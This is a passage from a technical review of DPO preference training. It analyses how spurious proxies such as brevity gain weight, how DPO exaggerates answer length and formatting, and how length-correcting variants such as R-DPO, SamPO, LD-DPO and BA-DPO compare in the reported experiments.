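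$$\mu = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(2\sigma(\theta^{\dagger\top} d) - 1\big)\, d\,\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12 (\theta^{\dagger\top} d)\, d\,\big] = \tfrac12\, \Sigma\,\theta^\dagger.$$

Substituting this into the equation for the resting point gives $\tilde\theta = \theta^\dagger/\beta$. The proxy's weight is zero in $\theta^\dagger$, so it is also zero in the trained policy. Mean bias and leakage cancel unless the correlation is perfect.

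This result also holds without the straight-line approximation. With unlimited data, logistic regression recovers the true weights whenever the labels are a logistic function of the features it uses. If the feature differences are normally distributed, the labels don't need to follow the Bradley–Terry model. Any labelling rule that depends only on a weighted sum of the intended features makes $\mu$ proportional to $\Sigma\theta^\dagger$, so the proxy still gets no weight.

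The theorem still holds after this check. Moya and colleagues take $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ as given, and they note that their theory does not require Bradley–Terry labels. But the stronger claim, that a model will put weight on every feature that correlates with true value, holds only if the proxy helps predict the winner beyond what the model's measure of the intended property already predicts. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, brevity got a weight of 1.12 because shorter answers won more often than accuracy alone could explain.

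Moya and colleagues' own simulations escape the cancellation in different ways. In their basic linear dataset, the probability of winning depends on the full feature difference, spurious features included, so the simulated labellers reward the proxy directly. A separate comparison used three kinds of data, with 10,000 pairs in each run:

- In one, the researchers drew the chosen-minus-rejected differences from a normal distribution with an arbitrary mean. There was no labeller, so nothing tied $\mu$ to $\Sigma$, and the spurious weights rose toward the level the equation predicts.
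- In another, the features were uncorrelated but the labellers rewarded both groups. The spurious weights ended above the straight-line prediction, and a correction for the curve of the logistic function brought the two into line.
- In the last, the features were correlated and the labellers rewarded only the causal ones, which is the cancellation case. The spurious weights overshot the predicted level and then drifted downward. They were still above it when training stopped after 15,000 steps.

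Moya and colleagues attribute the gap in the last case to margins that had grown too large for the straight-line approximation to be accurate. One would also expect a rise followed by a slow fall if a weight were returning to zero.

One of their experiments is harder to explain. The labels depended only on causal features, which had a correlation of 0.75 with the spurious features in training. When the researchers reversed that correlation in the test data, accuracy levelled off just below 50%, even as the training set grew from 200 to 50,000 pairs. By the algebra above, the proxy should have received almost no weight, and the researchers do not explain why it received so much.

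### A worked example with quality and brevity

A small example shows how a proxy can keep its weight. Let $\beta = 1$, and let the differences in quality and brevity within pairs be normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.6. Labellers look only at quality, and an answer one standard deviation better wins 60% of the time. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the mean label is 0.2 times the quality difference.

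The chosen answer is then 0.2 standard deviations better and 0.12 standard deviations shorter on average, so $\mu = (0.2,\ 0.12)$. It is shorter only because good answers tend to be short, not because the labellers cared about length.

Training reaches the optimum, which solves $\Sigma\tilde\theta = 2\mu$ and puts a weight of 0.4 on quality and 0 on brevity. The weight on brevity is 0 because mean bias contributes +0.375 and leakage contributes −0.375.

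**Training stops early.** After one small step, the weights on quality and brevity are in the ratio 0.2 to 0.12. If plain gradient descent continues in small steps, the weight on brevity rises to about 0.09, when the weight on quality is about 0.24. The brevity weight then falls toward zero, taking several times as long as it took to rise.

Training is slow here because most pairs give little information about which of the two features mattered. Gradient descent quickly finds the right sum of the two weights, since good short answers usually beat bad long ones. It finds the right difference between the weights four times as slowly, and at a correlation of 0.99 it would do so about 200 times as slowly. A developer who makes a single pass through the data could easily stop while the proxy still has much of its early weight.

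**Labellers also reward brevity.** Suppose the mean label is 0.2 times the quality difference plus 0.1 times the brevity difference. The optimal weights become 0.4 on quality and 0.2 on brevity. With these weights, DPO has fitted the labels correctly, so longer training will not change them.

**The model measures quality imprecisely.** Labellers again ignore brevity, but the model's internal measure of quality is now the true difference plus independent noise with variance 1. It still measures brevity exactly. The noise raises $\Sigma_{cc}$ from 1 to 2 and leaves $\mu$ unchanged, and the resulting weights are about 0.16 on quality and 0.15 on brevity.

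In this last case, training puts almost as much weight on brevity as on quality, even though the labellers never considered brevity. Brevity serves as a second clue to quality, which the model can't measure well. The same thing happens in ordinary regression when one of two correlated predictors contains measurement error.

The table shows how often each model would pick the better of two answers. The first column of results keeps the correlation between quality and brevity found in training, and the other two remove or reverse it.

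| | Weight on quality | Weight on brevity | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reaches the optimum | 0.40 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Training stops after one small step | 0.20 (relative) | 0.12 (relative) | 89% | 83% | 80% |
| Labellers also reward brevity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 90% | 85% | 83% |
| Model measures quality imprecisely | 0.16 | 0.15 | 79% | 70% | 61% |

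A model that had the same imprecise measure of quality but ignored brevity would pick the better answer 75% of the time in all three columns. Using brevity raises accuracy by three or four points on data like the training data, and the training loss reflects only that gain. After training, using brevity lowers accuracy by about five points when the correlation disappears and by 14 when it reverses.

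Once the correlation is removed, brevity favours the better answer no more often than the worse one, but the model still adds a brevity term to every comparison. That term is now noise, which makes the comparisons less reliable.

For the imprecise model, the ratio of the two weights has a simple form. If the noise has variance $v$ and the correlation is $\rho$, then

$$\frac{\text{weight on brevity}}{\text{weight on quality}} = \frac{v\,\rho}{1-\rho^2}.$$

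| Noise variance | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 50 |

This is probably the most relevant case for language models, because they can detect length or a bulleted list far more reliably than they can judge whether an answer is correct. An attribute that is easy to measure therefore has an advantage over a property that is hard to measure, even when the labels are perfectly fair. By the same formula, a model that judges accuracy better should rely less on brevity, all else being equal. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* describes reward models that reach high scores by relying on such attributes as verbosity, an agreeable tone or sycophancy, which correlate with the human labels.

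A proxy can also keep weight because it never varies separately from the intended property in the preference pairs. Moya and colleagues built a small reward-learning example in which the spurious feature always changed together with one causal feature, whose true weight was 0.1. The equation for the weights at which training settles then has no unique solution. Gradient descent that starts from zero moves both weights by equal amounts, so each should end up with about half of the 0.1.

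### Why more of the same data does not help

Moya and colleagues split the error in deployment into two parts. Let $J_Q(\theta)$ be the average log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the correct choices on the pairs it meets in use. Write $\theta_Q^*$ for the best weights for those pairs, $\theta_{\text{train}}$ for the weights that unlimited training data would produce, and $\hat\theta$ for the weights learned from $n$ pairs. Then

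$$J_Q(\theta_Q^*) - J_Q(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q^*) - J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}}) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

The estimation part comes from the limited sample. Apart from a small contribution from regularisation, their bound on it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs, so four times as many pairs roughly halve it. The shift part compares two sets of weights that don't depend on $n$, so collecting more pairs doesn't reduce it.

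Weight on a proxy does not always cause harm. If the intended features behave the same way in training and deployment, the change in the objective between the two is approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde\theta_s^\top\big(\mu_s^{(Q)} - \mu_s^{(P)}\big),$$

where $P$ stands for the training data and $Q$ for deployment. The model has to put weight on the proxy, and the proxy's relationship to good answers has to change. If short answers go on being the better ones by the same margin, this term stays at zero.

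In the example with an imprecise measure of quality, increasing the data from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs cuts the standard error of the weight on brevity from about 0.05 to 0.006, but the weight stays at about 0.15.

More data does help when the proxy's optimal weight is zero. If quality is measured precisely and labellers ignore brevity, any weight on brevity after training comes from chance, and more pairs reduce it. Knowing why the proxy has weight therefore helps in deciding whether to pay for more labels.

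In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) study this kind of chance failure. Their labels follow the Bradley–Terry model on the true rewards, but some answers appear in very few comparisons. An answer whose true reward is one point lower than its rival's still wins about 27% of the time, and if it appears only once and wins, that win is the only evidence about it.

In one constructed problem with three possible answers, the data cover the best answer well and a poor one hardly at all. Because the poor answer can win its few comparisons by chance, DPO has a probability of at least about 10% of ending up more than 0.15 below the best available policy, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The penalty for straying from the reference model does not prevent this. A good answer that appears rarely can also lose by chance, and then training makes a good starting model worse. More comparisons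 of the rare answer would correct either mistake.

### Tests with a neural network and a language model

The theory covers policies with a fixed list of features and small margins. Moya and colleagues tested whether its predictions hold more widely, first with a small neural network. They gave each item a hidden quality score and used it to generate the labels. Each item had ten causal features that tracked quality with noise, ten spurious features that correlated with it, and one shortcut feature that tracked it very closely. A fixed random network mixed all of these together, so the trained network did not receive them as separate inputs.

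After training on ordinary preference pairs, the network was about 70 percentage points more accurate when the spurious features agreed with quality than when they conflicted with it. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlation, accuracy was about 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing. It stayed near that level as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

The labels in this experiment depended only on quality, so biased labelling can't explain the result. Given the settings, the likely cause is that the causal features measured quality imprecisely. Each had noise as large as the spread of quality. If that noise was independent, averaging all ten features would still leave a noise variance of 0.1, while the shortcut's was below 0.001 on the same scale. Using the shortcut therefore helped a network predict these labels, and the experiment shows that a network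 will use it even when it has to find the shortcut itself.

The other test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta language model with about one billion parameters. Each prompt described two hotels and asked which was better for the user. A hotel's true value depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. The researchers also gave each hotel seven irrelevant attributes, including its street number, building age and lobby size, and set their correlation with its true value to 0.99. The label always marked the hotel with the higher true value.

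They trained the model with DPO on 5,000 pairs, in a single pass, and tested it on 2,000 pairs of each kind:

| Irrelevant attributes in the test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correlated with true value, as in training | 92% |
| Not correlated with true value | 74% |
| Correlated in the opposite direction | 64% |

As in the worked example, the figures drop when the correlation disappears and drop further when it reverses. Adding randomly labeled pairs of equally good responses, which Moya and colleagues call tie training, raised the last two figures. This supports the view that the irrelevant attributes caused the drop.

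Unlike the small network, the language model stayed above 50% under reversal, so it was also using the attributes that mattered. It may have learned to use them from the pairs, or it may already have associated low prices and short distances with good hotels. The paper gives no accuracy for the model before DPO training, so DPO could have lowered its accuracy on the reversed test, or raised it by less than on the ordinary test.

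Under reversal, the model was right 73% of the time when the second hotel was better and 56% when the first was, which suggests that it also favoured the second position. For the test without correlation, the paper reports 74.5% and 77.8% for the two positions but 74.0% overall. An overall figure can't be lower than both of its parts, so either one of the three is wrong or they weren't all calculated from the same set of answers. The result under reversal was stable when the test was repeated over five training runs, with accuracy averaging 64.1% and a standard deviation of about three points.

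The experiment also does not show why the irrelevant attributes kept their weight. Labeller bias is ruled out, because the labels did not depend on them. The model may have judged true value imprecisely, since it had to combine price, distance, rating and amenities, while each of the seven irrelevant attributes indicated the answer almost directly. Or a single pass may have been too short, because at a correlation of 0.99 gradient descent is very slow to separate the effect of true value from that of the attributes. Training for longer on the same pairs would help to distinguish these causes, because accuracy under reversal should recover if training was too short and stay low if the model can't judge true value well enough.

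The correlation of 0.99 is the main reason not to apply these percentages to real models. With a noise variance of 0.1, the formula above gives the proxy five times as much weight as quality when the correlation is 0.99, but only a tenth as much as quality when it is 0.6. Real preference data usually contain weaker associations, such as the one between lists and winning in the Skywork pairs. Moya and colleagues describe their design as deliberately controlled and say that natural preference data and much larger models should be tested next.

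## What DPO does with a length or style difference in the pairs

Length is one of several features a model might learn to weigh. In DPO, it also affects the reward directly, because the implicit reward is a sum with one term for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer.

### One term per token

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the implicit reward becomes

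$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the one at position $t$. An answer of 300 tokens contributes three times as many terms as an answer of 100. A separate reward model has no such sum, since it outputs one number for the whole answer.

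Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that this makes DPO favour long answers even apart from the labels. They say DPO overestimates the reward margin when the chosen answer is longer and underestimates it when the chosen answer is shorter.

Whether that is right depends on the sign of the terms. The table below compares a 300-token answer with a 100-token answer at $\beta = 0.1$. In every row, the chosen answer does better per token than the rejected one.

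| Log-ratio per token (chosen, rejected) | Margin if the chosen answer is long | Margin if the chosen answer is short |
|---|---|---|
| +0.02, −0.02 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| +0.02, +0.01 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| −0.01, −0.02 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The middle row is the case Lu and colleagues describe. If training has made the tokens of both answers more likely, the longer answer gets more reward just for its length. If training has made them less likely, as in the last row, the longer answer gets a larger penalty, and the error favors the shorter one. The last row is plausible because DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen answer along with the rejected one. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) discuss this tendency in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. Summing over tokens therefore makes the implicit reward sensitive to length, but does not by itself favor long answers.

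### The gradient for a long and a short chosen answer

With $\Delta$ for the margin between the two implicit rewards, one pair contributes the update

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t})\right].$$

DPO gives every token in the pair the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the update makes 300 tokens more likely and 100 less likely.

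Lu and colleagues say that an overestimated margin makes a pair contribute more to training. But the weight in front of the bracket, $\sigma(-\Delta)$, falls as the margin grows. In the middle row of the table, the weight is 0.38 for the long chosen answer and 0.52 for the short one. The long answer does, however, have more tokens in the bracket.

At each of those extra tokens, the answer could have ended but continued. The longer answer in a pair therefore contains about 200 more examples of continuing, which DPO makes more likely if that answer was chosen and less likely if it was rejected. If long and short answers are chosen equally often, by similar margins of length, these effects roughly cancel at the start of training. If long answers are chosen slightly more often, a small net push toward continuing remains, and DPO can lower the probability of stopping everywhere.

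A different argument appears in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024). They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and find

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}.$$

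Long answers have tiny probabilities because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. The ratio is therefore large when the chosen answer is long, and Liu and colleagues infer that DPO then concentrates on making that answer more likely. When the rejected answer is long, DPO mainly makes it less likely, which does not guarantee that the short chosen answer becomes more likely.

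The formula is correct, but the inference from it is doubtful because training changes the network's parameters, and a change in parameters moves a tiny probability by a correspondingly tiny amount. This cancels the effect in the formula, which is why the update above gives both answers the same weight. The proposed correction, described below, therefore has to be judged by its experimental results.

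### Answers twice as long as the data

The first detailed study of length in DPO is *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024). They trained Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF dialogues and on TL;DR, a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Long answers had only a slight advantage in either dataset:

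| Dataset | Mean length, chosen | Mean length, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 79.6 tokens | 75.7 tokens |
| TL;DR | 37.9 tokens | 35.2 tokens |

The researchers sampled 256 answers from each trained model. On average, these were about twice as long as the training answers, and many were longer than almost any in the pairs. Models trained with a smaller $\beta$, which lets the policy move further from the reference model, wrote longer answers.

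It may seem odd that a difference of four tokens could add eighty. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that it can. Take a policy that can learn only one thing, how soon to stop, and that starts with a 1 in 80 chance of stopping after each token. Its answers average 80 tokens with a standard deviation of about 80, close to the HH-RLHF figures. If the lengths of the two answers in a pair vary independently, the straight-line approximation from the previous section gives the length preference that best fits the labels:

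$$\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta n]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta n^2]} \approx \frac{2 \times 3.9}{10{,}900} \approx 0.0007 \text{ points of reward per token},$$

where $\Delta n$ is the chosen length minus the rejected length. This is a very weak preference. An answer 100 tokens longer than its rival would win about 52% of the time.

But the policy multiplies probabilities by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, each extra token makes an answer 0.7% more likely, and this compounds over the whole answer, so the average length rises from 80 tokens to about 186. At $\beta = 0.5$ it rises only to 90. At $\beta = 0.05$ there is no finite average, because the optimal policy never stops generating.

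A real model can change much more than where it ends its answers, so the calculation's match with the doubling reported by Park and colleagues is partly luck. The calculation still shows that DPO can fit the labels correctly and produce answers far longer than either answer in a typical pair.

Answers also grew longer early in training. In a run on HH-RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$, their length nearly doubled within the first tenth of an epoch. GPT-4's scores for the model peaked at that point, though the answers kept getting longer with further training. Park and colleagues suspect that the early gains in score came partly from GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

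### The implicit reward on the model's own answers

Park and colleagues then measured how the implicit reward related to length. It had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on answers that the trained policy wrote. They conclude that DPO, like RLHF, fails out of distribution. The implicit reward favours length on the policy's answers, which are longer than those in the pairs.

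A developer who checked the implicit reward for length bias only on held-out preference pairs would have found almost none, even though the model was writing answers twice as long as before.

The 30–46% figure is harder to interpret, because some correlation would appear even without a learned preference for length. When a policy writes its own answers, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at each token is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. The implicit reward therefore tends to increase with length, whatever the policy has learned. On the dataset's answers, which the policy did not write, the average can be negative. The policy's answers also vary more in length, so length can explain more of the variance in the implicit reward.

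Length explained at least 30% of the variance in implicit rewards even in models that Park and colleagues had trained with a length penalty, although those models wrote answers close to the original length. The doubling of answer length is therefore firmer evidence of length bias than the correlation.

### Training on long winners and on short winners

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of length by taking two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000. The chosen answer was always longer than the rejected one in the first subset and always shorter in the second. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu2-13B-SFT, on each subset and on the full dataset, and repeated each run with their corrected loss, SamPO, which counts equal numbers of tokens from both answers.

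The table gives the average score over five benchmarks, which cover school mathematics, instruction following, physical common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness. It also gives the score on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark.

| Training pairs | DPO, average | DPO, instructions | SamPO, average | SamPO, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always longer | 51.0 | 37.9 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
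| Chosen answer always shorter | 40.6 | 6.0 | 49.7 | 33.9 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 43.8 | 52.8 | 44.1 |

Before preference training, the model averaged 49.7 and scored 37.2 on instructions, so DPO on the short winners made it much worse.

The preferred answer is always the shorter one in the short subset and the longer one in the long subset, so a rule that looks only at length would predict every label in both. Lu and colleagues therefore can't be right that length is no longer a distinctive feature in the short subset and that the model should have to compare the content. The model trained on that subset with DPO probably learned to prefer shorter answers. A model that writes extremely short answers will fail at working through a mathematics problem or following an instruction to write several paragraphs, whereas one that writes too much will often still pass.

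Selecting pairs by length also makes the two subsets differ in other ways. For example, a long answer that loses to a short one may have rambled or made a particular kind of mistake.

The comparison between the two losses avoids this problem because both use the same pairs and labels. Changing only the way the loss counts tokens was enough to recover nine points on the short subset. This is the best evidence in the paper that the sum over tokens matters as well as the labels.

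### Learning the difference between two answers

DPO can exaggerate style in the same way. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) counted the sections with bold headings in a model's answers. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which wrote 5.9 such sections per answer on average. They then trained it on pairs whose answers had a fixed number of sections, and compared the results with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the given answers.

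| Training | Sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 3 | 6.1 |
| Imitating answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Imitating answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |

Imitation moved the model toward the examples. DPO moved it in the direction from the rejected answer to the chosen one and kept going. Both answers had fewer sections than the model already wrote, yet it ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. When both answers had three sections, the count barely moved, so DPO training in itself does not produce headings. (Overshooting is not unique to DPO, however. Imitating answers with nine sections produced 24.6.)

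The DPO loss contains nothing that stops the model from adding sections after the third. The answer with more sections won every comparison, and the Bradley–Terry model can fit that result only with an infinite difference in reward. Fisch and colleagues show that a large enough model then reaches the optimum by driving the rejected answers' probability to zero, whatever the value of $\beta$, and that it may shift nearly all the probability to answers that don't appear in the data.

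Geng and colleagues wanted the model to write more sections, and they use the result to argue that a strong model can learn from weak answers. The same mechanism applies when nobody meant to reward the attribute. But their pairs are an extreme case because one style feature predicted every label. In ordinary preference data, the longer or more structured answer often loses, which limits how large a reward training can attach to length or structure.

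### A fixed price per token

Several researchers have changed the DPO loss to keep length out of it. Park and colleagues add a penalty of $\alpha$ for each token to the objective from which DPO derives. The optimal policy then maximises $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$ instead of $r(x,y)$. The derivation otherwise runs as it does for DPO and gives the loss known as R-DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)\big].$$

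The new terms add to each pair's margin according to the difference in length. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of 1, as if length alone gave it a 73% chance of being preferred. This leaves less of the preference for the policy to account for, so training on the pair changes the policy less. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the margin starts at −1 and the pair changes the policy more.

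In Park and colleagues' experiments, the length penalty kept answers close to their original length. At the same $\beta$, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose slightly on HH-RLHF and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. Because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, it is fairer to compare models whose answers are equally long. Penalised models trained with a small $\beta$ wrote answers as long as those of unpenalised models with $\beta = 0.5$, and their win rates were close to 20 percentage points higher on HH-RLHF and 15 on TL;DR.

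R-DPO assumes that the same penalty per token is right for every prompt. The developer has to choose that penalty with little guidance from the labels. In the calculation with the stopping probability, a penalty of 0.0007 would cancel the length preference exactly, and a penalty of 0.01 would shrink answers to about ten tokens. Park and colleagues used 0.01 on HH-RLHF, and answers were still slightly longer than before training, so something else must have made the real model's answers longer. Perhaps labellers also liked things that take more words, such as detail.

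Other groups' results with R-DPO vary accordingly. When Lu and colleagues trained the same Pythia model on HH-RLHF, R-DPO's answers averaged 246 tokens, compared with 250 for ordinary DPO. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, R-DPO produced some of the shortest answers of any method.

### Counting the same number of tokens

SamPO, Lu and colleagues' method, removes the difference in the number of terms. If the shorter answer has $m$ tokens, it draws $m$ tokens at random from the longer answer and ignores the rest:

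$$\Delta_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta \sum_{t \in S_w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t})} - \beta \sum_{t \in S_l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t})}, \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = m.$$

This assumes that a random sample of tokens represents the whole answer, but the sample can miss the one token that makes a long answer wrong. Sampling also doesn't hide length completely, because the sum always includes the shorter answer's closing token but often omits the longer answer's.

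On HH-RLHF, SamPO's answers averaged 113 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO, and GPT-4 preferred them to the starting model's answers 83% of the time, compared with 74% for DPO's. SamPO does not reliably shorten answers, however, since its summaries on TL;DR were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens compared with 54.

A simpler approach is to average over tokens instead of adding them up:

$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

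Lu and colleagues tried a rescaled version of this and found it did slightly worse than sampling. SimPO, another variant of DPO, also averages over tokens but drops the reference model, so its reward depends on the average log-probability the policy gives to the answer's tokens.

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens, as SimPO does, assumes that an answer's quality depends on its typical token. It removes the advantage of having more terms, but an answer can still score well by being short and predictable. SimPO also has no reference model, so less keeps the policy near its starting point. In Lu and colleagues' test on HH-RLHF, SimPO's answers shrank to an average of 15 tokens. In one case, the preferred answer in the dataset offered to provide some links, while SimPO's was just "Sure!". GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time, which is a reason for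 caution about relying on GPT-4 as the judge. On TL;DR, where answers are summaries and need some content, GPT-4 preferred SimPO's only 33% of the time.

SimPO's results depend heavily on the model and settings, and they are not always so extreme. Lu and colleagues found that Llama3-8B-Instruct performed better and wrote shorter answers when trained with SimPO than with DPO.

### Discounting the extra tokens

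Liu and colleagues' method, LD-DPO, keeps the tokens that SamPO might discard but gives some of them less weight. Up to the length $m$ of the shorter answer, every token counts in full. Beyond that, the longer answer's tokens count only by a factor $a$ between 0 and 1:

$$\log \hat\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \le m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + a \sum_{t > m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

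With $a = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. With $a = 0$ the loss ignores everything after position $m$.

This assumes that the tail of a long answer is weaker evidence of its quality than the beginning. That is sometimes wrong, for instance when a worked solution gives its result in the last line. Liu and colleagues' tests also show that the tail matters. Llama3-8B-Instruct did best at $a = 0.5$, and reducing $a$ further made its answers worse and only slightly shorter. The best value was 0.3 for Llama2-13B-Chat and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

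They compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions and uses a GPT-4 model to compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the GPT-4 model's bias toward long answers. The table shows two of their six settings, one starting from a lightly trained version of Llama3-8B and the other from Meta's fully tuned version.

| Method | Lightly trained: tokens | Lightly trained: win rate | Fully tuned: tokens | Fully tuned: win rate |
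|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 167 | 8.4% | 326 | 38.3% |
| DPO | 235 | 12.6% | 393 | 40.2% |
| R-DPO | 155 | 12.2% | 318 | 41.1% |
| SimPO | 194 | 10.0% | 374 | 39.1% |
| SamPO | 200 | 14.6% | 368 | 40.8% |
| LD-DPO | 144 | 16.8% | 308 | 44.0% |

LD-DPO had the best win rate in all six settings. The comparison slightly favored LD-DPO, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $a$ for it but used one fixed penalty per token for R-DPO. Even so, the table shows that much of the length DPO adds is unnecessary, since three of the four corrections gave shorter answers than DPO on the fully tuned model and still beat it.

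### Estimating the labellers' bias

The corrections above apply only to length. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) lets the developer specify any attribute that a program can detect in an answer, such as being much longer than the other answer in the pair or containing Markdown formatting. It then estimates how much the labellers favour that attribute.

Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 otherwise, and let $b_k$ be labeller $k$'s bias toward it. The loss is

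$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + b_k\,(g(y_w) - g(y_l))\big)\big].$$

This has the same form as R-DPO, but the bias is learned along with the policy instead of being set by the developer. If the datasets do not record who labelled each pair, the method can use a single bias for all labellers. The policy learns less from a pair when the bias already explains the preference, more when the preference goes against the bias, and the same amount as in ordinary DPO when both answers have the attribute or neither does.

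Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels don't determine the size of the shared bias. If the reward of every answer with the attribute rises by some amount $c$ and every labeller's bias falls by $c$, all the predicted choices stay the same. The labels can show that one labeller likes long answers more than another does, but if every labeller likes them, the labels are equally consistent with long answers being better.

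The choice of $c$ matters because the optimal policy is exponential in the reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, $c = 0.8$ changes the odds of an answer with the attribute by a factor of nearly 3,000. By default, training starts with the biases at zero and the policy equal to the reference model. In the experiments, the bias parameter then took up most of the shared preference, so the policy kept roughly the reference model's rate of the attribute, including any bias the reference model already had. The developer can instead set a target rate.

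The researchers first tested BA-DPO on biases they had planted. They signed each UltraFeedback answer with a first name that suggests a gender and a race, and simulated 60 labellers who tended to favour some names. The reference model signed with each group of names about equally often. After DPO, the model used names from the favoured groups 96 to 99% of the time. BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of that shift. The simulated labellers followed the formula that BA-DPO assumes, so this was the easiest possible test of the method.

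A harder test used MultiPref, a dataset with judgements from 227 real annotators. An answer counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as its rival. The researchers trained models with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, then measured the length of the models' answers and a "held-out gap", which is the implicit reward's accuracy on new pairs that differ in length by this threshold minus its accuracy on pairs that do not. A large positive gap suggests that the model uses length to predict the labels.

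| Method | 0.5B: tokens | 0.5B: gap | 8B: tokens | 8B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.13 | 378 | 0.09 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 341 | 0.02 | 344 | 0.03 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.04 | 317 | −0.04 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.09 | 383 | 0.06 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the length DPO had added. R-DPO removed more, but its gap became negative, which Ferrara and colleagues take as a sign that the policy had come to prefer short answers. SamPO's answers were again longer than DPO's.

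A gap of zero may not be the right target. If some long answers are more complete, labellers will agree more easily on the pairs that contain them, and a good reward should predict those pairs better. Ferrara and colleagues could not use their judge model to check this, because at 8 billion parameters its scores rose with answer length.

BA-DPO corrects only for attributes that the developer names. Naming only one of the two planted biases left the other in the policy. Length-specific methods have the same limit. With a stronger per-token penalty, R-DPO cut answers to 138 tokens, but the share of answers containing Markdown rose above DPO's.

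### Scores instead of pairs

When a reward model supplies the labels, a developer can also train on its scores directly instead of turning them into pairs. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) do this in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*. Their method, QRPO, replaces each score with a quantile $q(x,y)$, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If the reference model's scores vary continuously, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the normalising constant has an exact value, $Z = \beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$. QRPO can then fit the implicit reward of a single answer to a fixed target:

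$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(q(x,y) - \beta \log Z - \hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\big].$$

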